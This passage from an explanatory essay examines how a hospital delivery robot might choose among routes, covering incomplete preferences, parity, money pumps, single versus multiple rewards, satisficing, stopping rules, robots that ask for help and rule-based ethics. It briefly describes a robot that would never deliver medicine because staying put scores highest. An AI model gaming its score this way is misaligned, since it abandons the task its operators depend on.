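| Route | Total if safety weighs 0.5 | Total if safety weighs 1 | Total if safety weighs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| B | 11.5 | 16 | 20.5 |
| C | 14.5 | 17 | 19.5 |
| D | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The robot ranks one route above another only if it has the higher total at every weight in the range. C beats D at every weight, so the robot rules out D. A, B and C each come first at some weight, so the robot leaves them unranked. If a point of timeliness is a minute, saving ten seconds on A adds about 0.17 to its totals. The improved route, A+, still beats B at one end of the range and loses to it at the other, so the robot has a preferential gap, just as the torn nurse does. *Incompleteness, Independence,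 and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes sets of utility functions as the dominant way to represent incomplete preferences, and this range of weights is a simple case of such a set.

### Parity, and what Chang wants from machines

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows a failure of comparison. She holds that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, but they can still be compared. To argue for this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step along the series can't turn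 a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

The same reasoning works for routes, since A becomes clearly worse than B if it takes enough extra minutes. But this reasoning has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so anyone who distrusts that paradox has reason to distrust the chain. Wlodek Rabinowicz gives a definition that is easier to apply: two options are on a par if it is equally reasonable to prefer either one. By this definition, two nurses can rank A and B in opposite ways without either being mistaken.

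Parity is awkward for software that sorts options because, as Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) note, it isn't transitive, unlike equality. A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. A robot that recorded "on a par" as equal scores would have to give all three the same score, and would lose the difference between A and A+. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with pizza toppings. If someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them, no set of scores with one number per topping can represent those preferences.

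In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that current AI systems assume one option is always better than, worse than or equal to another, and so force an answer where people would hesitate. She wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, who can resolve them by committing to an option. Chang thinks that someone who commits to philosophy over law gains a new reason to pursue it, and that machines can't create reasons this way.

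In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang also argues that a machine may choose at random between options it can't compare, but that being on a par never alone makes a random choice permissible. This rule would be hard to program, because both kinds of pair pass the small-improvement test and only something like the disputed chain distinguishes them. It also seems too strict for small matters. Wang finds it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, though not in the case of Sartre's student. For the hospital robot, the stakes of a trip are probably a better guide to whether it may choose at random than the relation between the routes.

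Wang doubts that current AI agents can recognise hard choices. A weighted sum always returns a winner or a tie, and a Pareto filter can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one or from indifference. The range of weights above partly answers this doubt, because a robot that uses it can report that A, B and C remain unranked. But the robot would only be repeating the hospital's own hesitation about which weights to use.

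### Choosing among unbeaten routes

Even with three unbeaten routes, the robot must leave the pharmacy by one of them. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which requires only that no other option be better. Routes A, B and C each meet the requirement for maximising, but no route meets the one for optimising. Olson's ORDER would have to change to support maximising, because the ranking is only partial. Keeping all the unbeaten routes justifiably rules out D, but it only postpones the choice among the other three.

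The robot could then pick at random. Picking once per trip does no harm by the hospital's own standards, but picking again along the way can. Suppose the robot sets out on A and, at the first junction, switches to B, which is no worse. At the second junction, it can return to A through a side passage, but the detour has cost two minutes, so this option is A−, which is A with a timeliness score of 7. A− totals 13 to B's 11.5 at the low safety weight and 15 to 20.5 at the high one, so the two are unranked and the robot may switch again. It then arrives two minutes later than if it had stayed on A, although its preferences permitted every step. If it flipped a fair coin at each junction, this would happen on about ten of its forty daily trips.

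This is a version of the money pump used on the stamp collector, but her circular preferences compelled each swap, whereas the robot's preferences only allow them. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), calls such a pump "non-forcing" and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit someone, since the exploiter may get only an even swap. He still thinks it counts against incomplete preferences. He argues that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational, and that if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational too.

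Thornley's answer is that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The robot turned down A at the first junction, so it may not take A− at the second and stays on B. B is not worse than A−, so the rule doesn't make the robot act against its preferences. Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent do so if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices.

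A robot with a floor plan comes close to meeting these assumptions, but to follow the rule it must also remember at each junction which routes it has already passed up. The rule needs an exception for surprises, too. If B turns out to be blocked, A− may be the only way left to the ward, and a robot that applied the rule literally would stop in the corridor.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves related results for agents that choose among whole plans. Such an agent picks any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan has beaten at an earlier stage. Petersen shows that, even under uncertainty, it never ends up with something worse than it could foreseeably have had. A critic replied in the comments on the paper that an agent which fixes a plan at the start then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the agent might pick differently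 if it faced the same choice again. Both descriptions fit the hospital robot, which would be predictable once it had set out but could take B today and A tomorrow.

Instead of tossing a coin, the robot could follow a default. It might keep to its current route unless another is better, which prevents the two-minute loss. But if a lift on route B leads to A+, a robot on route A will never reach that faster version of A, because B itself is no better than A. Comparing complete routes before departure prevents both mistakes. A fixed default such as "when in doubt, take B" is consistent and easy to explain to staff, but the same patients would hear the robot on every trip.

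Chang prefers that the robot ask a person, but the day manager and the night nurse may disagree, so the results are consistent only if the robot stores the answer. Asking forty times a day would also defeat the purpose of having a robot, and Wang argues that human supervision is insufficient in many settings. One of Wang's examples suggests an alternative. In research on liver transplants, each candidate policy ranks patients by a fixed formula, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor. Policymakers choose among the formulas after seeing how each affects deaths and regional fairness, so nobody has to weigh urgency against distance again for each organ. A hospital could similarly make one commitment, such as putting sleep first after ten at night, and have the robot apply it to every trip.

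The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced a further difficulty, which involves uncertainty. Suppose the main lift works half the time. Plan X leads to A+ if the lift is working and to B+, a slightly faster version of B, if it isn't. Plan Y leads to B if the lift is working and to A if it isn't. X seems better because it gives the same chances of slightly better routes. Yet A+ is no better than B if the lift is working, and B+ is no better than A if it isn't. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that an agent should base its preference on the probability of each outcome, and so prefer X. The robot with a range of weights automatically prefers X, because X has the higher average total at every weight.

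The robot can also avoid comparing values by judging each one separately. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes an agent that accepts any option that reaches a set level on every value, without adding the values up. If the hospital required at least 4 on each, only D would pass, even though the range of weights eliminated it. The formalisation also lets an option pass automatically on any value marked indeterminate. This is risky for a robot with a broken microphone, which would accept B despite its quiet score of 1 because it had not measured the noise.

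### Can one reward express every goal?

A robot trained by reinforcement learning usually receives a single number at each step, so its designers have to put speed, safety and quiet on a common scale before training begins. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such a number, so using one loses nothing. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that maximising reward could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, for example, would need perception, memory and the social skill to persuade children to make less mess. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that some aspects of intelligence need several separate rewards, and that relying on one creates unacceptable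 risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

The two papers partly address different questions, since a reward might make an agent very capable of pursuing a goal that the reward expresses badly. Mathematicians can settle the narrower question of which goals a single reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews the main results. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues divided an agent's possible policies, its rules for what to do in each situation, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses that division if every acceptable policy earns a higher total than every unacceptable one. They proved that a reward based only on the agent's current situation, not its history, cannot express some divisions.

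For example, suppose the hospital wants the robot to use the same corridor out and back, so that cleaners can close the other one. The robot earns a or b for going out by the left or right corridor, and c or d for coming back by the left or right. The acceptable policies earn a + c and b + d, and the unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. If the robot's description of its situation includes the corridor it came by, the designer can reward it for returning the same way, so whether one number is enough depends partly on what the robot remembers.

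In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward of this kind can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that if X is better than Y, a gamble between X and some third option is better than the same gamble with Y in place of X. Continuity excludes lexicographic orders, in which one value is so important that no chance of gaining on another can offset even the smallest risk to it. The fifth axiom requires, roughly, that delaying a difference by one step reduces its importance by a fixed factor.

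Ordinary safety limits can violate independence. Suppose a hospital wants the fastest deliveries that keep the average number of close passes per trip to ten or fewer. Route A averages 16, which exceeds the limit, so the hospital prefers route B, which averages 2. But a robot that alternates between A and B averages 9 close passes and a timeliness of 7.5, compared with 6 for B alone, so the hospital prefers the mixture to B. No single reward can reproduce these preferences, because if B earns more than A on average, any mixture of the two earns less than B.

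*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses limits of this kind to argue against the reward hypothesis. It concedes that an agent with several drives can still fit the hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine the drives and any changes in their weights can be included in the agent's situation. It also cites a 2022 proof by Miura that several rewards can be strictly more expressive than a single reward. Other researchers have begun to develop alternatives to a single reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) provides axioms for rewards ranked by priority, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a separate reward for each objective so that ethical trade-offs stay visible.

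By 2026, it was clear that a single reward can express any goal that meets the five axioms, but not every goal. Abel and Ho add that single rewards are popular largely because they are convenient to use with the standard algorithms for planning and learning. That is a good reason to use one when the goal meets the axioms. If the hospital's staff really are torn between A and B, their preferences fail the first axiom, and an engineer who trains the robot on a single reward makes the choice for them.

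## When to stop deliberating and what to accept

The hospital robot has to stop deliberating at some point so that it can deliver the medicine. It must decide when to stop looking for more routes, when to stop measuring the ones it has found, and whether the route it currently prefers is good enough. These decisions are separate. For example, the robot might find every route but stop measuring too early, having scored them only on length. Even if it finds every route and scores each one fully, there may be none the hospital would accept.

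### Good enough on every value

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon described an agent that only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, an approach he named satisficing a year later. The boundary between the two groups is the agent's aspiration level. In one of his examples, a homeowner will sell for any price above $15,000. Simon gave two reasons for treating offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory. Offers often come one at a time, so the seller must answer the first before seeing the second. Extra money may also bring so little extra satisfaction that two categories are a fair approximation.

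When several values matter, Simon's agent sets an aspiration level for each and accepts only an option that meets all of them. He recommended this for values with no common denominator, such as the salary and the climate that come with a job. The hospital can use this rule without saying how many minutes an injury is worth.

| Minimum score on every value | Routes that pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | C and D |
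| 4 | D |
| 5 | None |

The hospital still has to know what a score of 4 means. On the original safety scale, it means 12 close passes, which rules out A, which has 16. On the wider scale, A would pass too. Setting the minimum in close passes and minutes avoids this problem, because "no more than 12 close passes" means the same on any scale.

Satisficing saves effort because the robot can take the first route that passes without examining the rest. Simon tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ variations, but by looking only for a clearly good move, he needed to examine fewer than 100. However, a satisficing robot ignores differences between passing scores. With a minimum of 3, it takes whichever of C and D it examines first.

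### When the top-ranked route fails

Olson's procedure ranks the routes before it tests them. Suppose it ranks by total score and requires at least 4 on every value. The robot proposes C, which has the highest total, and rejects it because it scores 3 for timeliness. D would pass, but the robot never proposes it.

To run this test, the designer has to pass the three separate scores to ACCEPT along with the total. ACCEPT receives only the output of AGGREGATE, and a total of 17 doesn't show that one of the scores is 3.

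Olson's three rules for keeping alternatives fail here as they did when the robot rejected B because of noise. If the robot considers all four routes together and its cues don't change, it proposes C in every round, whether it keeps all the routes or only the one it took. If it keeps none, it has no route to propose.

The robot does find D if it considers one route per round and discards each route it rejects. It rejects A on safety, B on quiet and C on timeliness, then accepts D. It reaches D whatever the order, because no other route passes, and takes two and a half rounds on average. The method works because the only route in a round always ranks first, so the ranking has no effect.

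A designer who wants to keep the ranking can make it agree with the test. If the same minimum applies to every value, the robot can rank routes by their lowest score, which puts D first with a 4. If D fails, all the other routes fail too, because their lowest scores are no higher, so the robot only needs to test D. If the minimums differ between values, the robot can subtract each minimum from the corresponding score and rank the routes by their smallest margin.

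### How long to keep looking

With only four routes, the robot can look at them all, but other searches have no obvious end. Suppose the robot has delivered the medicine and needs somewhere to wait without blocking anyone. It passes one alcove after another and gives each a score from 0 to 1, with every score in that range equally likely. Each look uses time and battery charge worth 0.02 on the same scale.

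Let x be the best score so far. The next alcove beats it with probability 1 − x. If it does, its score lies somewhere between x and 1, so the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2.

The robot should keep looking while this gain exceeds 0.02. The gain equals 0.02 when (1 − x)² = 0.04, which gives x = 0.8, so the robot should take the first alcove that scores at least 0.8. It needs to consider only the next look. Its best score can't fall, so once the gain from another look drops to 0.02 or below, the gain from later looks can't rise above 0.02 again.

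If alcove scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each look deducts 0.02, a robot that accepts the first alcove scoring at least 0.8 makes five looks on average. Its average score is 0.90, or 0.80 after deductions. A threshold of 0.7 would leave it with 0.78, and a threshold of 0.9 would leave it with 0.75 because it would need ten looks on average. For any deduction c per look up to 0.5, the best threshold is 1 − √(2c). If each look deducts 0.08, the best threshold falls to 0.6.

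In this example the best policy is a form of satisficing with an aspiration level of 0.8. In an appendix, Simon worked out a related case in which the homeowner has to sell by a fixed day. The lowest price the owner should accept on any day is the price they would get on average if they turned down that day's offers and acted optimally afterwards. The owner can calculate this price by working backwards from the last day.

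The same method works for a robot that can't return to an alcove it has passed. If looking carries no penalty but the robot must take the last alcove if it gets there, its expected score there is 0.5, so it should accept anything above 0.5 at the second-to-last alcove. At the alcove before that, the threshold is 0.625, because half the time the next alcove will be acceptable, with an average score of 0.75, and otherwise the robot moves on to the last one, with an expected score of 0.5. One alcove earlier, the threshold is about 0.70. The threshold falls as fewer alcoves remain, even though the later alcoves are no worse.

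Simon objected that such calculations need almost complete information about future offers. On a crowded ward where no alcove scores above 0.6, a robot with a threshold of 0.8 would never stop looking. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. The cost rule also requires the cost of looking and the benefit of a better option to be on one scale, and Simon's central argument was that agents generally don't have one. A hospital that won't weigh delay against sleep can't say whether a look costs 0.02 or 0.08. It can still set aspiration levels, although choosing them may take a lot of thought.

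### What another computation is worth

A robot can decide whether to keep thinking in the same way it decides whether to keep looking. In the early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from carrying it out and continuing optimally, minus its cost. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that the agent stops and takes the best action it knows when no available computation has a positive value.

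Suppose the robot picks the route with the highest total, and C has 17 points and B has 16. It could check the ward's bed list to see whether anyone is sleeping along B. There is a one-in-four chance that the rooms are empty, which would raise B's total to 19. Otherwise, B's total would fall to 15. The robot would switch to B only if the rooms were empty, and would then gain two points, so the check has an expected gain of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points. If a point is worth a minute and the check takes six seconds, the delay loses only 0.1 points, so the robot should check. If the check could only move B's total to 15.5 or 16.5, it would be worthless, because the robot would choose C either way.

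At that rate, Olson's robot would lose about 0.06 points in the 3.7 seconds it took to choose a room, which is small compared with the one-point difference between the best two routes.

The exact value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate, because it depends on everything the agent might compute next. A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will act immediately after the next computation, but this can make the agent stop deliberating too soon. *Learning to select computations* (2017) illustrates this with a prediction task. A program predicts which of two outcomes will happen, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. It can run simulations before answering, but each one slightly reduces its score.

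Suppose a robot is predicting whether a lift will come within a minute, starting with no opinion. One simulation in which the lift comes raises its confidence to 2/3, so it can expect 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point. A second simulation will agree with probability 2/3, raising the expected reward to 1/2, and disagree with probability 1/3, lowering it to 0. The average is still 1/3, so under the shortcut the robot stops. But if it ran the second simulation, and a third whenever the first two disagreed, it could expect 0.4 points. This improvement of 0.067 would take 1.33 extra simulations on average. If each one subtracted 0.01 points, they would be well worth running.

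Reasoning more carefully about what to compute takes extra computation. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent that already reasons well is likely to do worse with perfect reasoning about what to compute than with none, since it would reach the same answer using more computation. A moderate amount can do better than either extreme, and in approximate planning the one-step shortcut has outperformed using no such reasoning.

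*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) separates the choice of what to compute from the choice of what to do. The distinction matters when a robot compares routes by simulating trips, because it can try a bad route repeatedly without waking a sleeping patient if that helps it choose a good one. Methods designed for slot machines, where every trial wins or loses money, are too cautious about simulated trials. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) notes that roboticists have used reasoning about computation to decide when a motion planner should stop improving a path and to handle exceptional situations in self-driving cars.

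### How many cues to consult

The robot can also save effort by measuring less. Take-the-best, which the household robot used to search for the book, consults cues in order of past accuracy and stops at the first one that favours a single option.

Stopping after the first cue sometimes loses no accuracy. Suppose three yes-or-no cues help to predict which of two lifts will arrive first, and the best weights for them are 4, 2 and 1. The second and third weights add up to 3, so those cues can never overrule the first. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the last two add up to 5 and can overrule it, so a robot that stops after the first cue will sometimes choose differently from one that adds up all three.

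Ignoring cues can even make predictions more accurate. Olson reports that in 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested simple methods on 20 data sets and found this effect in some of them. The usual explanation is overfitting. A method that calculates a weight for every cue also fits chance variation in its data, and with seven cues and ten past trips, one unusual afternoon can change a weight considerably. A simpler method makes a more consistent error but is less sensitive to which trips happen to be in the data, so it can predict better when data are scarce. For a robot that makes forty trips a day, this reason for ignoring cues should gradually disappear as data accumulate.

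David Shanks and David Lagnado objected in 2000 that it is often unclear beforehand which heuristic suits a decision, so an agent can't know when it is safe to stop early. Experience may help with this. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto found that in three of four experiments, people initially preferred a weighted sum, whether or not it suited the task. Participants gathered too much information even when they had to pay for it, but they eventually learned to favour a more suitable method. A robot could learn in the same way if it received feedback on which of its predictions were right.

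All this evidence concerns questions with right answers. If the hospital robot applied take-the-best to its routes and started with safety, it would choose B, as a lexicographic order does, without considering noise. But noise matters because it affects patients' sleep, so the robot shouldn't ignore it as it would an accidental pattern in the data. It is safer to let the robot estimate each value from few cues, for example by predicting the number of people in a corridor from the time of day alone, but still require it to estimate every value.

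### Which searches are sure to end

In Olson's analysis, whether a robot that keeps rejecting its choices eventually stops deliberating depends on how its sets of alternatives and cues change from round to round.

| What happens between rounds | Is the search sure to end? |
|---|---|
| Both sets stay the same | Yes. The next round would repeat the last, so the robot can stop after one failure |
| At least one set keeps shrinking | Yes. The set eventually runs out |
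| A set keeps growing and neither shrinks | Only when there is nothing left to add, which may take far too long |
| One set grows and shrinks irregularly, and the other does the same or stays fixed | No |

Ordinary satisficing belongs in the third row, because the cues stay fixed while new alternatives keep arriving. Engineers usually add a time limit or a maximum number of rounds. In economics, *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) treats satisficing as one of a class of stopping rules for choosing from a sequence, and proves that these are exactly the rules a computer can carry out.

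The second row needs a correction because the rule "keep what TAKE chose" doesn't always shrink the set. Olson says it does, provided the robot knows all the alternatives at the start. But when the robot rejects C under this rule, C is still the only route left, so TAKE chooses it again, and the set keeps its one member however many rounds follow. In the book search, too, all four rooms tied in the first round and none dropped out. That search was sure to end only because the robot used up a cue in every round.

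The first row also needs a guarantee of stopping, which Olson's pseudocode lacks. The procedure gives up only when it has no alternatives or no cues left, so it would run forever if neither set changed, unless the designer added a check for repeated rounds. A stricter rule prevents this by requiring every failed round to permanently remove at least one alternative or one cue. With four routes and three cues, the robot would then give up after at most six failed rounds.

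### When nothing is good enough

If the hospital requires a score of at least 5 on every value, all four routes fail. Simon expected an agent's aspiration level to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and to rise when they are easy to find. Lowering every minimum to 4 makes D acceptable, but the hospital could also lower just one minimum and leave the other two at 5.

| Standard that changes | Routes that now pass |
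|---|---|
| Timeliness, from 5 to 4 | D |
| Timeliness, from 5 to 3 | C and D |
| Safety, from 5 to 2 | A |
| Quiet, from 5 to 1 | B |

Any of the four routes can pass, depending on which standard the robot lowers. D needs the smallest change in points, but a point of timeliness may matter more to the hospital than a point of quiet. The staff should therefore decide beforehand which standards the robot may lower, in what order and how far. If the safety standard has no lower limit, a month of beds parked in the corridors could lead the robot to treat a safety score of 2 as normal.

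Simon also suggested widening the search. He once gave students and friends a problem whose outcome depended heavily on an unpredictable event. They were very reluctant to choose from the options he offered and tried to invent less risky ones. The robot might similarly consider leaving ten minutes later, when the corridor has cleared, or asking a porter to carry the medicine. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it responds to failure by widening its search rather than lowering its standards.

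The robot can also stay where it is, but a designer should be careful about scoring that as an ordinary alternative. A robot that never leaves the pharmacy gets 0 for timeliness and 10 each for safety and quiet. Its total of 20 is higher than any route's, so a robot that maximised the total would never deliver anything. In Olson's terms, staying put is not an alternative, because it doesn't get the medicine to the ward. If the robot stays put, it should report a failure so that somebody can deliver the medicine another way.

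### Robots that ask for help

The robot can ask a person for help instead of giving up. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. Suppose someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score, and the robot keeps those that score above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

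KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows:

1. Researchers collect example situations (400 in this case) and mark the right action in each.
2. They record how much confidence the model gave to each right action.
3. For a success target of 85%, they choose a threshold that about 85% of the right actions reach.

If new situations resemble the examples, the robot will keep the right action among its options about 85% of the time, even if the model's confidence scores are unreliable. A less reliable model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, a version based on Google's PaLM 2 needed help in 67% of cases, while one based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 needed it in 86% for the same rate of successful plans.

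Ren and colleagues also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. Over 50 trials with KnowNo, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, close to the target of 75%, and asked for help at 58% of the steps. With a simpler method that had the same planning success, it asked at 72% of the steps, and when it never asked, it completed only 38% of the tasks. Even with KnowNo, the robot needed help at least once in 92% of the trials.

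The guarantee assumes that people answer faithfully and that the robot can carry out whatever action they choose. *LBAP* (2024) addressed the second assumption by combining the language model's confidence with a check on whether each action is feasible. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, February 2026) went further with a robot that distinguishes uncertainty about what someone wants from inability to do it.

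Their robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each as a series of images. A model that handles both images and text describes the results in words, and a second such model judges which of them fit the instruction. It can also answer "none of the above". Conformal prediction again decides which answers to keep:

- If the robot keeps one movement, it carries it out.
- If it keeps more than one answer, it asks a question.
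- If it keeps only "none of the above", it asks a person to guide the arm, and later learns from the correction.

Before judging the movements, the model lists what the person might have meant. Suppose someone wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that evaluated only the movements would tend to pick that hole, while one that first listed the possibility of a left-handed user is more likely to detect that the robot may have no suitable movement.

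Yuan and colleagues calibrated the method on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. In one task, a real robot arm had to put a cup into one of two bins. They tested the method on 40 of the same 80 instructions, so the wording was not new, but the robot generated new movements each time. The table shows how often it succeeded, with 20 trials in each cell.

| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
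|---|---|---|
| Original control program | 35% | 35% |
| With a model choosing the movement, uncalibrated | 80% | 50% |
| With calibration and questions | 85% | 65% |
| With calibration, questions and learning | 90% | 80% |

Each trial counts for five percentage points, so the improvement from asking questions about ambiguous instructions was three trials. The effect on mistakes was larger. Given ambiguous instructions, the uncalibrated version carried out a wrong movement in eight of 20 trials, while the version that asked questions did so in two. In another five, it correctly recognised that it had no suitable movement.

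After learning from corrections, the robot succeeded more often, but its wrong movements with ambiguous instructions rose from two to four, and it no longer declined to act in any trial. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but a hospital would want to know whether a robot that learns to do more also becomes less likely to stop when it should. In a harder simulated task, placing a nut on a peg, the final success rates were 70% for clear instructions and 65% for ambiguous ones, both below the target.

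The method also required little human effort. In the cup task, people guided the arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its control program disagreed. In a task of inserting a block into a hole, the first two figures were 5% and 6%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of human effort, which is reasonable for someone standing beside the robot but less so for a nurse who has to leave a patient to answer. They also assumed that the predicted images and their descriptions were accurate.

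When several actions would be acceptable, KnowNo is designed to keep at least one of them, while Yuan and colleagues' method is designed to keep them all so that the person can see every acceptable option. If the hospital's minimum is 3 and both C and D pass, a satisficing robot can take either without asking. Offering both makes sense if the staff care about the difference, but it interrupts them on every such trip.

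To calibrate its robot this way, a hospital would also need examples with the right route marked. In the cup experiment, the researchers could mark the right answers themselves, because a clear instruction specified one bin and an ambiguous one allowed either. In a hospital, the day manager might mark route A and the night nurse route C for the same delivery. A robot that met its 85% target would then be right only by the standards of whoever marked the examples.

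## Rules that exclude alternatives whatever their score

When no route meets the hospital's minimum scores, the staff can lower a minimum. They would keep other limits, such as the ban on entering the isolation ward, even if that meant no delivery. Suppose a fifth route, E, runs through that ward and scores 10 for timeliness, 9 for safety and 9 for quiet. If the robot treats entering the ward as a loss of 10 points, E's total drops from 28 to 18. That still beats C's 17, so the robot takes E. A penalty of more than 30 points would always keep the robot out of the ward, because no route can total more than 30, but such a penalty amounts to a ban.

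Enough speed can outweigh a value such as quiet, but never a rule. Badea (2022), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, handles both cases by sorting values into layers called strata. The strata are ordered lexicographically, so a lower stratum can never outweigh a higher one, but values within the same stratum can offset one another.

In Badea's example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. An action gets +1 for each value it promotes and −1 for each it demotes. If Hal's life is the only value in the top stratum, he takes the insulin. If both lives are in the top stratum, taking the insulin and leaving it both total zero there, so the less important stratum below decides. That stratum holds only Carla's property rights, so Hal leaves the insulin.

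### Three places for a rule

Suppose the hospital allows at most nine close passes per trip and otherwise wants the quietest route. Routes A, B, C and D have 16, 2, 10 and 8 close passes, so only B and D comply. At shift change, ten more people walk along every route, and no route complies. The robot's behavior then depends on where in its procedure the designer put the rule.

| Where the rule acts | B and D comply | No route complies |
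|---|---|---|
| As a filter before ranking | D, the quieter of the two | No route |
| At the top of a lexicographic order | D, after B and D tie on the rule | B, which exceeds the limit least |
| As a check on the chosen route | D, after the robot rejects C | No route, but the robot has a ranking to show the staff |

A filter removes routes before the robot scores them, which saves the most work. A check after scoring takes more work but lets the robot report which route scored highest and which rule excluded it. In Olson's procedure the check belongs in ACCEPT, and the procedure reaches D only if the designer lets the robot drop a rejected route and try the next one.

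The lexicographic version always produces a route, but its choice depends on how the designer measures a violation. At shift change, all four routes exceed the limit of nine close passes: B has 12 and the others have at least 18. The robot takes B if the rule counts the passes over the limit. If the rule checks only whether a route exceeds the limit, all four routes tie and the robot takes C, the quietest, with 20 close passes.

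### A blood-delivery robot

A robot parked in the pharmacy can refuse every option fairly safely, but this is harder for one that meets an obstacle halfway through an urgent delivery. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital robot that is carrying blood and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, then wait before driving on, or it can sound a loud air horn and drive on at once. Asking delays the delivery, while the horn annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre.

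The robot's first-level value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second-level value is never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to get there without delay. A setting called the morality level places these goals below both values (3), between them (2) or above both (1). The robot then ranks its plans lexicographically by the resulting order of levels.

| Where the robot is | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
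|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the theatre | Asks | Sounds the horn | Sounds the horn |
| Near the theatre | Asks | Asks | Sounds the horn |

Grandi and colleagues suggest level 2 for blood that surgeons need during an operation, and would rule out level 1 so that the robot's goals never override safety. With this setting, urgency can override the rule against annoying people but not the rule against danger. Whoever labels deliveries urgent can therefore let the robot annoy people, and if a ward labels every delivery urgent, its patients will hear the horn all day.

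No plan in this example satisfies all the robot's values and goals. Grandi and colleagues use the term "moral conflict" for any situation in which no plan satisfies every value, even if some of the values have little to do with morality. The robot could set aside as few values as possible until some plan satisfies the rest, but counting alone gives absurd results. If a robot must either kill somebody or leave a door open, the two options count as equally good because each sacrifices one value. The levels prevent this. They also make choices easy to explain, because a single level determines which of two differently ranked plans is better.

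A computer can quickly compare two given plans, but finding out whether any plan would satisfy every value is PSPACE-complete, so the search can take far too long in practice. A robot may therefore break a rule without knowing whether another plan would have avoided it.

The example also assumes that people always move when the robot asks. If somebody refused, the level-3 robot would wait indefinitely, because sounding the horn would violate a value, while never arriving would only frustrate its goals. The model treats each value as either satisfied or not, which suits a rule such as "never sound the horn near the theatre" better than a value such as quiet, which can be partly satisfied. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried the model on a robot.

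### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

A car in traffic can't wait indefinitely, and sometimes every path open to it breaks a rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method nuTonomy used to specify how its self-driving cars should behave. Each rule gives every possible course of events a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The method has no concept of an infeasible option, because the car must still take the least terrible option when all of them may be terrible.

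The scores therefore have to distinguish bad violations from worse ones. If a rule gives 1 point for any speed above 45 km/h, a car that is already speeding has no reason to slow down. Multiplying the time above the limit by the excess speed gives it a reason. Similarly, a collision rule can score collisions by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes even when it can't avoid hitting someone.

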